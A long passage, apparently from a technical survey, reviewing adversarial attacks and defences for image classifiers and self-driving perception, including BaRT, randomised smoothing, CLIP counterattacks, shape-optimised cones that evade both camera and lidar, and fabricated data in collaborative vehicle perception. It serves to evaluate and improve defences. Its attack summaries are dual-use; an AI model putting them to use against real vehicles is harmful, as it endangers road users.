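If an attacker can too easily average over one random transformation, a defender can try many at once. *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) combined many individually weak defences into one, called BaRT. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a later study of several defences, lists BaRT's transformations, including JPEG compression, swirling, noise, zooming, colour changes and denoising. For each image, BaRT selects several of these at random and applies them in random order and at random strengths.

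In NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, the team explains that it could defeat each of the 25 transformations individually, but hoped that no single perturbation would survive all the combinations. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a network with ten transformations per image kept 36% accuracy under attack. The best earlier defence in the comparison kept 1.5%, so the team announced a 24-fold improvement. The defence also lowered accuracy on clean images from 76% to 65%.

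Their attack already used EOT, with up to 40 samples. Some transformations had no usable gradient, such as JPEG compression, which rounds numbers off. For each of these, the team trained a small neural network to imitate the transformation and used the network's gradient instead. This technique, backward pass differentiable approximation, had worked well against earlier defences.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that the imitations of BaRT's transformations were poor. They rebuilt BaRT, since its designers could not release the code, and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet. Each output pixel of the imitation network depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the network could not reproduce a crop, which moves parts of the image much further. Errors also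 built up when the attacker chained several imitations together. The rebuilt defence had a clean accuracy of 88%. The table shows its accuracy under EOT attacks that differed only in how they estimated the gradient, and the results for a version containing only transformations with exact gradients.

| How the attack estimated the gradient | Full BaRT | Only transformations with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
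| Mostly from imitation networks, as in the original test | 52% | 65% |
| By treating every transformation as if it left the image unchanged | 36% | 41% |
| From exact gradients wherever they exist | 25% | 26% |

The attack's original method did worse than ignoring the transformations. More than half of the accuracy that BaRT seemed to keep in this test was due to a fault in the attack.

Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best defence of this kind they could, to check whether BaRT had failed only because it was badly tuned. They used 33 types of transformation, tuned their strengths and frequencies by automated search, and averaged the network's output over many transformed copies. Standard EOT cut the accuracy of this defence only from 89% to 71%, which would have made the defence look successful, but their own attack cut it to 6%.

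The difference lay in how noisy the gradient was. A pixel change that helps the attacker when the image is rotated left may hurt when it is rotated right. With such a wide range of transformations, the average gradient over a handful of copies is mostly noise, so the attack's steps have no consistent direction. Sitawarin and colleagues reduced the noise in three ways. They averaged the network's raw scores over the copies and then maximised the gap between the best wrong class and the right one, whereas standard EOT calculates a loss for each copy and averages the losses. They gave more weight to the parts of the gradient that vary least between copies. They also used momentum, which carries forward the direction of earlier steps, so each step in effect draws on far more copies than it samples. All three changes mattered, since the new optimiser without the new loss left accuracy at 23%,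 and the other two changes without momentum left it at 51%.

Averaging over the randomness is the right principle, but a plain average can be too noisy to reveal how weak a defence is. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of a defence that merely spoils the attacker's gradient, such as one-step attacks beating iterative ones. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued that a defence showing none of these signs should not be assumed sound, because the list does not cover every case.

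The results on CIFAR-10 were less one-sided. The tuned defence kept 30% accuracy against the new attack, while an undefended network kept none. Randomness may therefore give some real protection on small images, although a better attack could lower that figure too. A network trained on adversarial examples, without randomness, kept 45% on CIFAR-10 and 37% on Imagenette. Sitawarin and colleagues also trained their randomised network on adversarial examples, which raised its accuracy under attack to 41% on CIFAR-10 but only to 9% on Imagenette. Their attack needed more than a thousand steps to reach full strength, but it was practical to run only 50 steps per training example.

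BaRT's designers also pointed to the amount of computation an attack requires. Their attacks took almost a year of computing time on specialised hardware, and they compared the defence to cryptography, where breaking a system need not be impossible as long as it takes too much computation. Athalye and colleagues reject this kind of argument, writing that a defence is no more robust than another just because it takes ten times as long to attack. I think the growth rate matters most. Adding one bit to a cryptographic key doubles the work of guessing it, but nobody has shown that the work of attacking BaRT grows in a similar way. An attacker who designs a poster or sticker also does this work only once and can then use the design many times.

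Randomness can even help an attacker who is allowed to resubmit the same image, since a deterministic classifier would give the same answer each time. Sitawarin and colleagues measured average accuracy over random draws, but note that in some settings it may be more realistic to count a single mistake in several trials as a failure. If an attack works on 30% of draws and the attacker can submit the image ten times, at least one attempt succeeds about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7^10).

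### A vote that comes with a proof

Randomised smoothing also classifies many random copies of an image, but it makes a mathematical guarantee about the result. The method takes an ordinary classifier f and adds Gaussian noise (random changes that follow a bell curve) to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier g then returns the class that f gives most often across the noisy copies:

g(x) = the most likely value of f(x + noise), where the noise has standard deviation σ

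Suppose f returns the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation shorter than R can change the answer of g, where

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, with brightness measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

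If σ = 0.5 and f classifies 90% of the noisy copies of a stop sign correctly and the other 10% as something else, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. An attacker could change a single colour value of one pixel by 163 steps out of 255, or 100 values by 16 steps each, without changing the result of the vote. A change of the same length spread evenly over all 150,528 colour values in a 224-pixel-wide image would alter each value by less than half a step.

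The proof works because the attacker must choose the perturbation before the noise is added, and the perturbation only shifts the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. When the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues showed that a shift of a given length removes the most votes when the classifier's boundary between the two classes is flat and at right angles to the shift. In this worst case, a perturbation of length 0.3 in the example lowers the share of stop-sign votes from 90% to 75%, and one of length 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where the guarantee ends. The proof does not depend on the attacker's method or knowledge, so a better gradient estimate cannot defeat it.

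The system cannot calculate p_A exactly, so it estimates a lower bound by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds on ImageNet and left at most a 0.1% chance that the stated radius was wrong. A prediction without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. In the table, certified accuracy is the share of test images that g classified correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least the length shown.

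| Length of perturbation | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on clean images | Best noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 37% | 57% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 19% | 57% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 12% | 44% | 1 |

These certified figures are lower bounds, whereas BaRT's 36% was an upper bound that a better attack later reduced. The protection is modest, however, and adding noise to extend the radius makes clean images harder to recognise. The fast version of the method also abstains when the vote is close, and Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation slightly shorter than the radius R can make it abstain often. For a car that needs to recognise a stop sign, an abstention may be almost as bad as a wrong label.

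The guarantee doesn't cover a large patch, because a patch is a very long perturbation. A patch 50 pixels wide fills 5% of a 224-pixel-wide image but contains 7,500 colour values. If it changes each by half the brightness range, its length is 0.5 × √7,500, or about 43, which is 14 times the longest perturbation in the table. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label, the method could certify a radius of only about 4σ. Covering this patch would therefore take noise with a standard deviation of nearly 11 times the brightness range, and no classifier could recognise anything through that much noise. A better proof could not enlarge the radius, because Cohen and colleagues showed that it is the largest that can be certified from σ and the vote shares alone.

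### Glimpses and attention

A model can also get several looks at an image by examining different parts in turn, as people do when their eyes jump from point to point. *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (2014) used this idea before it was adopted as a defence, training a network to recognise handwritten digits from up to seven glimpses, each too small to hold a whole digit.

In *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019) tested a model of this kind against white-box attacks. A large network first turns the image into a 28-by-28 grid of features. A controller with a memory then selects parts of the grid to attend to, reads a summary of them and updates its memory. It does this up to 16 times. They trained the model on adversarial examples and compared it with a network of the same underlying type, ResNet-152, trained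 in the same way.

The attacks tried to make the models choose a randomly selected wrong label. They ran for 1,000 optimisation steps and could change each pixel value by up to 16 out of 255. Under attack, the ordinary network kept 29.5% accuracy. The attention model kept 34.0% with two rounds of attention, 38.0% with four, 38.5% with eight and 38.7% with 16. Zoran and colleagues describe a "computational race" in which more rounds of attention help against longer attacks. However, going from four rounds to 16 added only 0.7 points, which suggests that the benefit soon levels off.

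When the attacker accepted any wrong label, a strengthened version of the model had an accuracy of only 9.8%, against 6.3% for ResNet-152. When each pixel could change by at most 4 steps out of 255, the figures were 46.75% and 39.7%. These gains are small, but they are better supported than those of BaRT because the attack could follow exact gradients through the whole model. An attack that used no gradients did worse, which suggests that the gains were not just due to obscured gradients. However, Zoran and colleagues acknowledge that their attack may not be the best one for a sequential model.

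Some of their attacks drew the model's attention away from the main object. In one image, the perturbation made a group of branches in the background look faintly like a bloodhound, and part of the model's attention moved there. When a model chooses where to look, an attacker can manipulate that choice too. The glimpses also share one grid of features, which the network computes only once, so a perturbation that corrupts the grid affects them all.

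Foveation copies another feature of the eye, which sees sharply only at the centre of its gaze. Some foveated models blur the surroundings, and others crop them away. *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* (Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy, 2024) studies two models that crop, neither designed as a defence. GFNet first processes the whole image shrunk to 96 by 96 pixels, then up to three crops of the same size from the full-resolution original, choosing each based on what it has already processed. FALcon starts from a grid of points, expands a box around each point where it detects signs of an object, and classifies the contents of the box with the highest confidence.

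Mukherjee and colleagues used ordinary classifiers to make adversarial versions of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, then tested the glimpse models on them. Across four attacks built on ResNet-34, accuracy was 12% to 32% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 41% to 58% for GFNet. When they built the attacks on ResNet-50 itself, its accuracy fell to 0% and GFNet's was 32% to 52%, but this comparison favours GFNet because it faced only transfer attacks while ResNet-50 faced white-box ones. The preprint describes the active models as two to three times as robust as the ordinary network. The 2025 journal version reports a more modest gain of 2% to 21%.

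Mukherjee and colleagues assume throughout that the attacker does not know the details of the network. They chose this threat model to measure what they call inherent robustness, and say they are not proposing a defence. The study therefore gives no evidence about a white-box adaptive attacker, who would optimise the perturbation through the shrinking, the cropping and the choice of crops together. Random resizing once kept 97% accuracy against attacks that were not designed to counter it. Part of GFNet's advantage may have the same cause, because shrinking an image to 96 pixels also disturbs a finely tuned perturbation. Mukherjee and colleagues name low resolution as one source of the robustness.

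### Many scales and many views since 2024

In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence that gives a network several slightly noisy copies of an image at different resolutions at once. It combines predictions from the network's intermediate and last layers, using a rule that prevents one layer's confident prediction from deciding the result. The defence did well against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Perturbations made to fool the network also looked to people like the target class, which seemed to show that the network processed images more as people do.

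Later that year, a team that included Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr found that the randomness and the method of combining predictions were masking the gradient. With standard adaptive techniques, they cut the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to below 15%. The defence's good AutoAttack score was weak evidence of robustness, because AutoAttack tends to stop as soon as it finds one misclassification, which may be due to chance when the classifier is random. Two years earlier, Sitawarin and colleagues had found that AutoAttack left their own randomised defence with 85% accuracy, while their attack left it with 6%.

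*When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, applies the idea to CLIP, a model that classifies an image by finding the text description that best matches it. The defence, MAC, needs no retraining. It makes several copies of the image with small random rotations, shifts and changes of scale, and sometimes blur, noise or colour changes. For each copy, it searches for a small perturbation, a "counterattack", that moves CLIP's internal representation as far as possible from its starting point. MAC applies more of this perturbation when a further random alteration changes the representation a lot, which it treats as a sign of an attack. It then averages the scores over all the copies.

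On ten datasets that require fine distinctions, such as between aircraft models, plain CLIP averaged 58.9% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% under an ordinary white-box attack on CLIP. With MAC, the figures were 58.7% and 45.2%. This is a striking improvement with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but the attack was not designed to counter MAC.

One result shows that this attack was not the strongest available. On the aircraft dataset, a larger CLIP model with MAC scored 28.0% on clean images and 31.3% on attacked ones. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under the best possible attack can't be higher than accuracy on clean images. The designers instead read the result as a sign that the counterattack restores damaged representations very well. An ordinary attack may leave a recognisable trace that MAC can reverse, and an attacker who knew about MAC would avoid leaving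 it.

MAC's designers built an adaptive attack with the right objective. It runs the complete defence at every step and uses EOT to raise the loss on the averaged scores. However, it calculates the gradient as if the defence left the image unchanged. Sitawarin and colleagues had tested this shortcut on BaRT's differentiable transformations, where accuracy was 41% when the attack used the shortcut and 26% when it used exact gradients. The shortcut is particularly doubtful for MAC, which depends on operations that move pixels. Without the rotations, shifts and changes of scale, its accuracy under ordinary attack falls from 45.2% to 6.0%. A gradient that ignores how these operations move pixels assigns its corrections to the wrong ones. An attacker could use the operations' exact gradients instead.

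The adaptive attack also ran for only as many steps as the ordinary one, which was 100 for most versions of CLIP. The attack on the tuned random defence took more than 1,000 steps to level off. MAC's accuracy in this test is therefore an upper limit on its robustness. An attack with exact gradients through the geometric changes, less noisy averaging and more steps would be a much better test, though MAC might still do well in it.

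### What copies of one image cannot add

All these defences compute their copies from the same attacked image x + δ. Each copy is t(x + δ), where t crops the image, rotates it, adds noise or selects a glimpse. The random numbers used to choose t are independent of the scene, so any number of copies together contain no more information about the scene than x + δ does. If the perturbation has made a stop sign and a speed limit sign impossible to tell apart in x + δ, no set of copies can distinguish them.

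In a typical adversarial image, a person can still see the right object, but the network fails because it uses the pixels badly. Classifying altered copies of the image can help the network use the pixels better. Randomised smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies, so the result depends less on any tiny feature, which is why smoothing can offer a guarantee. But a fixed network could in principle learn to use the pixels equally well, and adversarial training without any randomness beat the tuned random defence on both datasets.

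Keeping the random draw secret adds less protection than it seems to, because the defence must still hold when the attacker knows the distribution behind the draw. Random resizing failed under this condition. The defender could choose a wider distribution, but the classifier would then have to recognise a wider range of altered images. BaRT's varied transformations reduced its clean accuracy by 11 points, and smoothing loses 23 points as σ rises from 0.25 to 1.

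Patches are easier to defend against because they alter only part of the image. Suppose a system divides a square image 224 pixels wide into 100 equal tiles, classifies each tile separately and counts the votes. A square patch 50 pixels wide can touch at most 16 tiles, so at least 84 votes are unaffected. The patch can move 16 votes from the right label to a wrong one, which closes a gap of 32. If the right label leads by more than 32 votes, no patch of that size can change the result, whatever its pattern and even if the attacker knows the method. However, a tile 22 pixels wide often shows too little of an object to identify it, so wide margins are hard to obtain.

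The tiles also cannot recover anything the patch covers. If a sticker hides the digits on a speed sign, every crop of that photograph lacks them, so the system needs a measurement from somewhere else.

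## Several cameras, sensors and vehicles

A second camera or another sensor can supply a new measurement of the scene, but its value depends on what the system does when the measurements disagree.

### Cameras with overlapping views

Where the views of several cameras overlap, a system can run a detector on each image and compare the results. It can also match points between two images to estimate distance, or merge information from all the cameras into one map of the surroundings and detect objects in that map.

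Răduţoiu, Sperl and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems*, tested the first arrangement. They placed three cameras in a line, 70 centimetres apart, to imitate the front cameras of a car, and connected each to its own copy of the YOLOv3 detector. They displayed adversarial patches on a screen at three distances of up to 2 metres. The patches were white-box appearing attacks, each designed to make the detector report a person, car, traffic light or stop sign that was not there. A patch succeeded on a camera if the detector reported the intended object with a score above 50%.

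The team made one set of patches with ShapeShifter, the older method for fooling a detector with a physical sign. For the other set, they developed Transcender-MC, which renders the patch on a virtual object as three neighbouring cameras would see it and optimises the patch for all three views. This is EOT with the attacker's views arranged like the defender's cameras. The table gives success rates per trial, where a trial is one patch shown at one distance.

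| Result | ShapeShifter | Transcender-MC |
|---|---|---|
| Patch fooled at least one camera | 51% | 71% |
| Patch fooled all three cameras | 22% | 33% |

The first row applies to a car that reacts to a detection from any camera, and the second to one that requires all three to agree.

The cameras' errors were far from independent. Patches had a 51% chance of fooling at least one camera and a 22% chance of fooling all three. If the cameras had erred independently and at equal rates, the chance of fooling all three would have been only about 1%. Part of the difference arises because the trials mix good patches with bad ones, but a real attacker would use a good one. Răduţoiu and colleagues scored patches on a scale up to 9, on which a patch that fools only two cameras can score at most 5. The best fifth of their "person" patches averaged 7.16.

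Designing for three cameras helped most when the patch was at an angle. The team rendered the patches on virtual objects turned by small random angles and showed the pictures to the cameras. ShapeShifter's "person" patches had fooled all three cameras in 48% of the original trials, but on a tilted billboard the rate fell to 3%, compared with 22% for Transcender-MC's patches. On a virtual T-shirt, whose surface bends the patch, the rates were 3.9% for ShapeShifter and 15% for Transcender-MC.

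The cameras' views probably differed more in the laboratory than they would on a road. A camera 70 centimetres to one side of the centre sees the screen from about 25 degrees off centre at 1.5 metres, but from about 2 degrees at 20 metres, where a car needs to decide whether to brake. A patch that works on one front camera at that distance is therefore likely to work on its neighbours. The experiment also did not test a detector that merges the three images before detecting objects.

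### One object that both camera and lidar miss

A lidar differs from a camera much more than a second camera does. It measures distance, which a camera doesn't record, but captures little of an object's colour or surface pattern. Many self-driving systems fuse data from both. Some run a separate network for each sensor and merge the two lists of detected objects using fixed rules about which detections match and which sensor takes priority. Others use a neural network to combine the data, sometimes before any objects have been detected.

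*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) examined the assumption that makes sensor fusion look secure, that an attacker cannot fool every sensor at once. Stickers change an object's colour but barely affect lidar. False laser pulses can fool lidar, but nobody had shown that they also fool a camera-based detector. Combining stickers with laser pulses would require precise timing. Changing an object's shape, however, alters both the distances the lidar measures and the outlines and shading the camera records.

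The team simulated how an object would look to both sensors and optimised its shape so that both networks would miss it. In the earlier notation for multiple views, they searched for a shape in the intersection of A(camera) and A(lidar). They counted an attack as successful only if both networks missed the object, so a successful attack defeats any rule for merging the networks' final lists of detected objects.

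They tested a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car on combinations of networks from two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware. They inserted each object into 100 recorded road scenes, 7 metres ahead of the car. The networks detected the normal objects in every scene, but both missed the reshaped ones in 91% to 100% of scenes, depending on the object and the networks. The reshaping moved surface points by about 3.4 centimetres on average. Random dents of similar average size worked in only 8% of scenes. This suggests that shapes that fool both sensors are rare, but an optimiser can find them.

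The reshaped cone also worked at distances from 5 to 35 metres, fooling both networks in about 96% of rendered views with EOT and about 80% without it. In a simulator, an Apollo car travelling at 30 km/h hit the reshaped cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the normal cone in all 100. Neither sensor's network detected the reshaped cone in any frame, so waiting for another frame would not have helped.

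The physical evidence is weaker. On a real road, a car's lidar network detected a 3D-printed cube in only 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for a plain cube, but the test had no camera. Cao and colleagues built a miniature road, with a cone at less than one-sixth scale, to test both sensors together. Both networks missed the reshaped cone at 18 of 20 positions, while the system detected a normal one at 19. All the positions were in a small area equivalent to 3 to 3.5 metres from the car. The team did not drive a real car towards a full-sized object, and they tested only fusion by fixed rules, not by a neural network.

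Among the defences they tried, smoothing the sensor data reduced the attack's success rate to 66% without making normal cones harder to detect, and retraining one detector on attacked examples reduced it to 69%. Both results are for attacks that were not adapted to the defence. The team also suggested adding radar, or cameras and lidars mounted further apart, but did not test this. Radar would add a condition for the attacker to meet but would not rule out the attack, since an object's shape affects radar echoes too.

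### Attacks on the object and attacks on the signal

A reshaped traffic cone affects both the lidar and the camera because both sense the same object. But an attacker who fires laser pulses at the lidar, or uses sound to shake a camera's stabiliser, corrupts only that sensor's signal. The other sensors still measure the true scene, so their readings can conflict with the corrupted signal.

A contradiction between sources helps only if the system acts on it. In *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) traced how an error passes from a sensor through the driving software to the brakes or steering. In a system that fuses sensors, a false object in the lidar data leads to braking only if the lidar dominates the fusion. The review also lists three papers on physical objects that disappear from both camera and lidar data. The same condition gives little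 protection against these attacks because both sources are wrong.

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, showed that a driving system can fail under attack when it does not make good enough use of a sensor that still works. They attacked only the cameras of Transfuser, a driving network that combines camera and lidar data, on a 1.1-kilometre simulated route. The lidar worked normally throughout. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each collision or traffic violation. Transfuser scored 100 without an attack and 0.13 when the cameras received blurred images at every step. Blurring one frame in 11, or about two a second, reduced the score to 36.

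When sensors disagree, the system also has to decide which to rely on. If the lidar reports an obstacle that the camera does not, someone may be hiding a real obstacle from the camera or injecting a false one into the lidar. As with successive frames, braking on any single report guards against attacks that hide obstacles but helps attacks that create false ones. The system cannot tell from the disagreement alone which attack is under way, but it would have a reason to rely on a lidar that can authenticate its own pulses.

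Some attacks also target information that only one sensor can provide. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) point out in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* that only a camera can read traffic signs or see the colour of a traffic light. A lidar can confirm that a speed limit sign is there, but not whether the limit is 50 or 80.

### Learning what consistent cameras look like

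Sahu and colleagues also built a detector, AD², to raise an alarm when someone tampers with the cameras. It takes images from the left, centre and right cameras at two moments 0.05 seconds apart. A small network condenses each image into 64 numbers. One module then compares the three cameras, another compares the two moments, and a final layer labels the current images as normal or as showing one of three attacks: blur caused by sound, a digital attack that makes object detectors register objects that aren't there, or electromagnetic interference that leaves coloured strips across the picture.

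The team trained AD² on one simulated route and tested it on another, where it labelled all 4,450 samples correctly. Even if the 1,780 normal samples were independent, zero errors among them would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.17%, or two false alarms a minute at 20 frames a second.

The score also doesn't show that AD² works by checking consistency. Its data include pairs with only the earlier images attacked, labelled normal, and pairs with both sets attacked, labelled as attacks. A pure test for change over time would raise a false alarm on the first kind and might miss the second. To label both correctly, AD² must also recognise attacked images, and it was trained on examples of all three attacks. CyberDet, an earlier detector designed for image classifiers, was 98.1% accurate on the same data, although it has about 20 times as many parameters.

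Sahu and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, and assumed that attackers do not know about the detector. They argue that evading it would require very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns, which would be difficult to achieve amid background noise. This argument is reasonable for the two attacks on camera hardware, but it does not apply to the ghost-object attack, which alters the digital image directly. An attacker with that access could optimise the three images to fool both the driving network and AD².

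### Two models looking at one image

Chen and colleagues compare two models that do different jobs on the same photograph. An object detector draws a labelled box round each object, while an instance segmentation model marks the pixels that belong to each object. A box and a mask match if they have the same label and overlap sufficiently, for example by at least 50%. If M objects match, and the models report D boxes and S masks, the consistency score simplifies to

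C = 2M / (D + S)

If the detector reports ten objects and the segmentation model reports eight, with seven matches, C is 14/18, or 0.78. If an attack makes the detector report 40 objects, only six of which match, C falls to 12/48, or 0.25. The system raises an alarm when C falls below a chosen threshold.

The team tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 street photographs, using white-box attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 16 out of 255. They reported performance mainly as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen clean image has a higher consistency score than a randomly chosen attacked one. Guessing would give 50%, while every pair scored above 85% and the best reached 99.9%. One of the best pairs also detected 99.9% of attacked images at the chosen threshold. Chen and colleagues do not state the false-alarm rate at that threshold, so it is unclear how often the system would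 raise false alarms in ordinary driving.

This comparison provides less independent evidence than a second camera, because both models receive the same altered pixels. An attack on one often damages the other, especially when they share a backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. One attack aimed only at a detector cut the accuracy score of a segmentation model with the same backbone from 19.8 to 1.5. Pairs that shared a backbone were still the best at detecting attacks, because the two models hallucinated different objects in different places. Their disagreement revealed the attack, but neither model gave the right answer.

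An adaptive attacker would try to make both models wrong in the same way. Chen and colleagues tried this by adding a term to the attack that rewards similar outputs. Clean images had an average consistency score of 0.91, and attacks on a single model lowered it to 0.1 or less. An attack on both models gave 0.34, and the adaptive attack raised this to 0.52 while still removing nearly all of both models' accuracy. The AUC fell to 0.95. This result is useful because the attack directly targeted the consistency check and did not defeat it. But the accuracy figures suggest that the team tested a pair with different backbones rather than one of the best pairs, and they acknowledge that the attack could be improved.

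The attacks also tried to cause as many errors as possible, which makes them easiest to detect with a score averaged over the whole image. Suppose both models correctly report the same ten objects, and an attacker then hides one pedestrian from the detector alone. Nine objects still match, so C is 18/19, or 0.95, which is higher than the average for clean images. If the attacker hides the pedestrian from both models, C stays at 1. The defence did flag a printed stop sign that the segmentation model found and the detector missed at 20 and 25 metres, but a single missing object affects the score much more in an empty street than in a crowded one. Checking each object separately would help if the pedestrian were hidden from one model, but not if it were hidden from both.

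### Vehicles that share what they see

Another vehicle can provide a view from a completely different position, including the far side of an obstruction. In collaborative perception, nearby vehicles exchange raw lidar measurements, features that a network has extracted from them, or lists of detected objects. Unlike a car's own sensors, the other vehicles may be controlled by an attacker. If each has an independent 5% chance of being controlled by an attacker, the chance that at least one is rises to 23% with five vehicles and 64% with 20.

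When vehicles share sensor data, one attacker can more than cancel the benefit of several honest vehicles. Li, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Among Us*, simulated six vehicles at a junction, with one car receiving features from the other five. They measured the car's average precision, a score that penalises both missed objects and false ones. It scored 63.5 using only its own lidar and 81.3 when all five other vehicles were honest. When one of the five sent features altered to cause as many errors as possible, the score fell to 39.7.

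ROBOSAC adapts a standard statistical method for fitting data that contain gross errors. The car first detects objects on its own. It then selects a few helpers at random, combines their data with its own and detects objects again. If the two sets of detections are similar enough, it accepts the combined result. Otherwise it tries another random group, up to a set limit, after which it relies on its own sensors.

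If a share η of helpers are dishonest and the car selects s of them, the chance that a group is entirely honest is about (1 − η)^s. The chance of finding at least one honest group in N draws is then

p = 1 − [1 − (1 − η)^s]^N

If 20% of helpers are dishonest and each draw picks three, a single draw succeeds with probability 0.8³, or 51%, and the chance that at least one of seven draws succeeds is just over 99%. In the simulation, ROBOSAC with up to seven draws scored 77.3, close to the 78.0 achieved with three honest helpers.

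The formula overestimates the chance of drawing an honest group from a small team because it assumes an unlimited pool of helpers. With two dishonest helpers among five, only one of the ten possible groups of three is entirely honest, so the chance per draw is 10%, not the 22% that the formula gives. By the formula, 19 draws should give a 99% chance of finding an honest group, but the true chance is 86%, which matches the rate that Li and colleagues measured. Time also limits the number of draws, since their computer could manage only about seven per lidar frame.

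A more basic difficulty is that correct reports can disagree with the car's own view, because helpers are useful for detecting things the car cannot, such as a pedestrian behind a lorry. ROBOSAC therefore has to tolerate some disagreement, and a false report of one pedestrian may fall within that tolerance. Li and colleagues, whose attacks caused many errors at once, acknowledge that an attack with subtle effects on the output could evade the check, though they knew of none at the time.

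Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, studied attacks that add or remove one object at a place the attacker chooses. The attacker controls one participating vehicle and sends false lidar points or features. Encryption and message signatures do not help, because the attacker is a legitimate member of the group and falsifies the data before signing it. Checks based on the physics of lidar do not help much, since the attacker can simulate the shadows and point spacing of a real object. Each attack succeeded in more than 86% of simulated scenarios. In tests with three real vehicles, the attacks could run in real time and cause hard braking and collisions.

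To detect false data from other vehicles, Zhang and colleagues have every vehicle share a map that marks each area as free, occupied or unknown. The receiving car looks for places that one vehicle marks as free and another as occupied, then merges the maps and checks its detected objects against them. It treats a detected car in free space as suspicious, along with any moving obstacle that matches no detected object. The method caught 91.5% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of about 3%, but it works only if at least one vehicle sharing truthful data can see the affected area. A conflict between two maps also does not show which vehicle sent false data.

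Later attackers have made smaller changes. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes how an attacker can shift the reported positions of objects, evade anomaly detection and plan false reports over time to cause unsafe driving. The paper also proposes a defence that examines individual objects and is better at detecting such local changes.

Tracking the accuracy of each vehicle's reports over time may help, but an attacker can lie about one object while building up trust with correct reports about others. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) addresses this with a separate trust score for each suspicious combination of vehicle and object. In a simple version of such a score, a vehicle with *a* correct and *b* false reports has trust (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 2). A vehicle with 100 correct reports about other traffic and five false ones about a pedestrian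 scores 0.94 overall, but only 0.14 for the pedestrian. The proposed method uses the lowest of these separate scores to limit trust in the whole vehicle.

Such a score still needs evidence that the reports about the pedestrian are false. If only one other vehicle can see behind the lorry, the receiving car can't check the reports against an independent observation until it can see that area itself.

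## Video models and checks between frames

A car with no other vehicle nearby can still compare its latest camera frame with earlier ones. It can give a whole clip to a model trained on video, or run an image model on each frame and check that the results are consistent. The benefit of either method depends on whether an error in one frame is confined to that frame.

### How attacks on video models use time

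A video classifier gives one label, such as "bench press", to a clip of perhaps 16 or 40 frames. In *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, Wei, Zhu and Su (2018) showed that altering a few frames can be enough to make the classifier mislabel the whole clip. They attacked networks in which an image model processes each frame and a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one frame to the next, turns the results into class scores. Their white-box attack altered only the first few frames of each 40-frame clip.

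| Frames altered, out of 40 | Share of frames | Videos misclassified | Average change per pixel, in brightness steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 20% | 100% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 10% | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 59.7% | 1.93 |

If an image classifier labelled the frames separately and the system took a majority vote, one bad frame in 40 would rarely change the result. In the recurrent network, the bad frame corrupts the memory, which affects how the network labels the clean frames that follow. The effect fades. In one example with eight altered frames, the network labelled the last four frames correctly.

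Wei and colleagues also compared networks with different types of memory, this time altering the first 20 frames. The white-box attack fooled two networks with long memories on every video, a simpler recurrent network on 95.2%, and a network that only averages its frames on 87.3%. Perturbations built for the averaging network fooled one of the long-memory networks more often (96.8%) than they fooled the averaging network itself. So a model that reads a whole clip can be easier to fool than one that treats frames separately, because its memory spreads the error.

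Attacking a live stream is harder because the attacker doesn't know where each clip starts. Li, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, studied a classifier that reads 16 frames at a time through a sliding window. They computed perturbations for the same frame at different positions in the window and found little similarity between them. The average correlation between the fifth and ninth positions, for example, was 0.39. A perturbation computed for one position therefore lost much of its effect at another.

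They solved this by optimising a 16-frame perturbation p for every possible starting point:

maximise the average of L(clip + shift(p, o)) over all offsets o from 0 to 15

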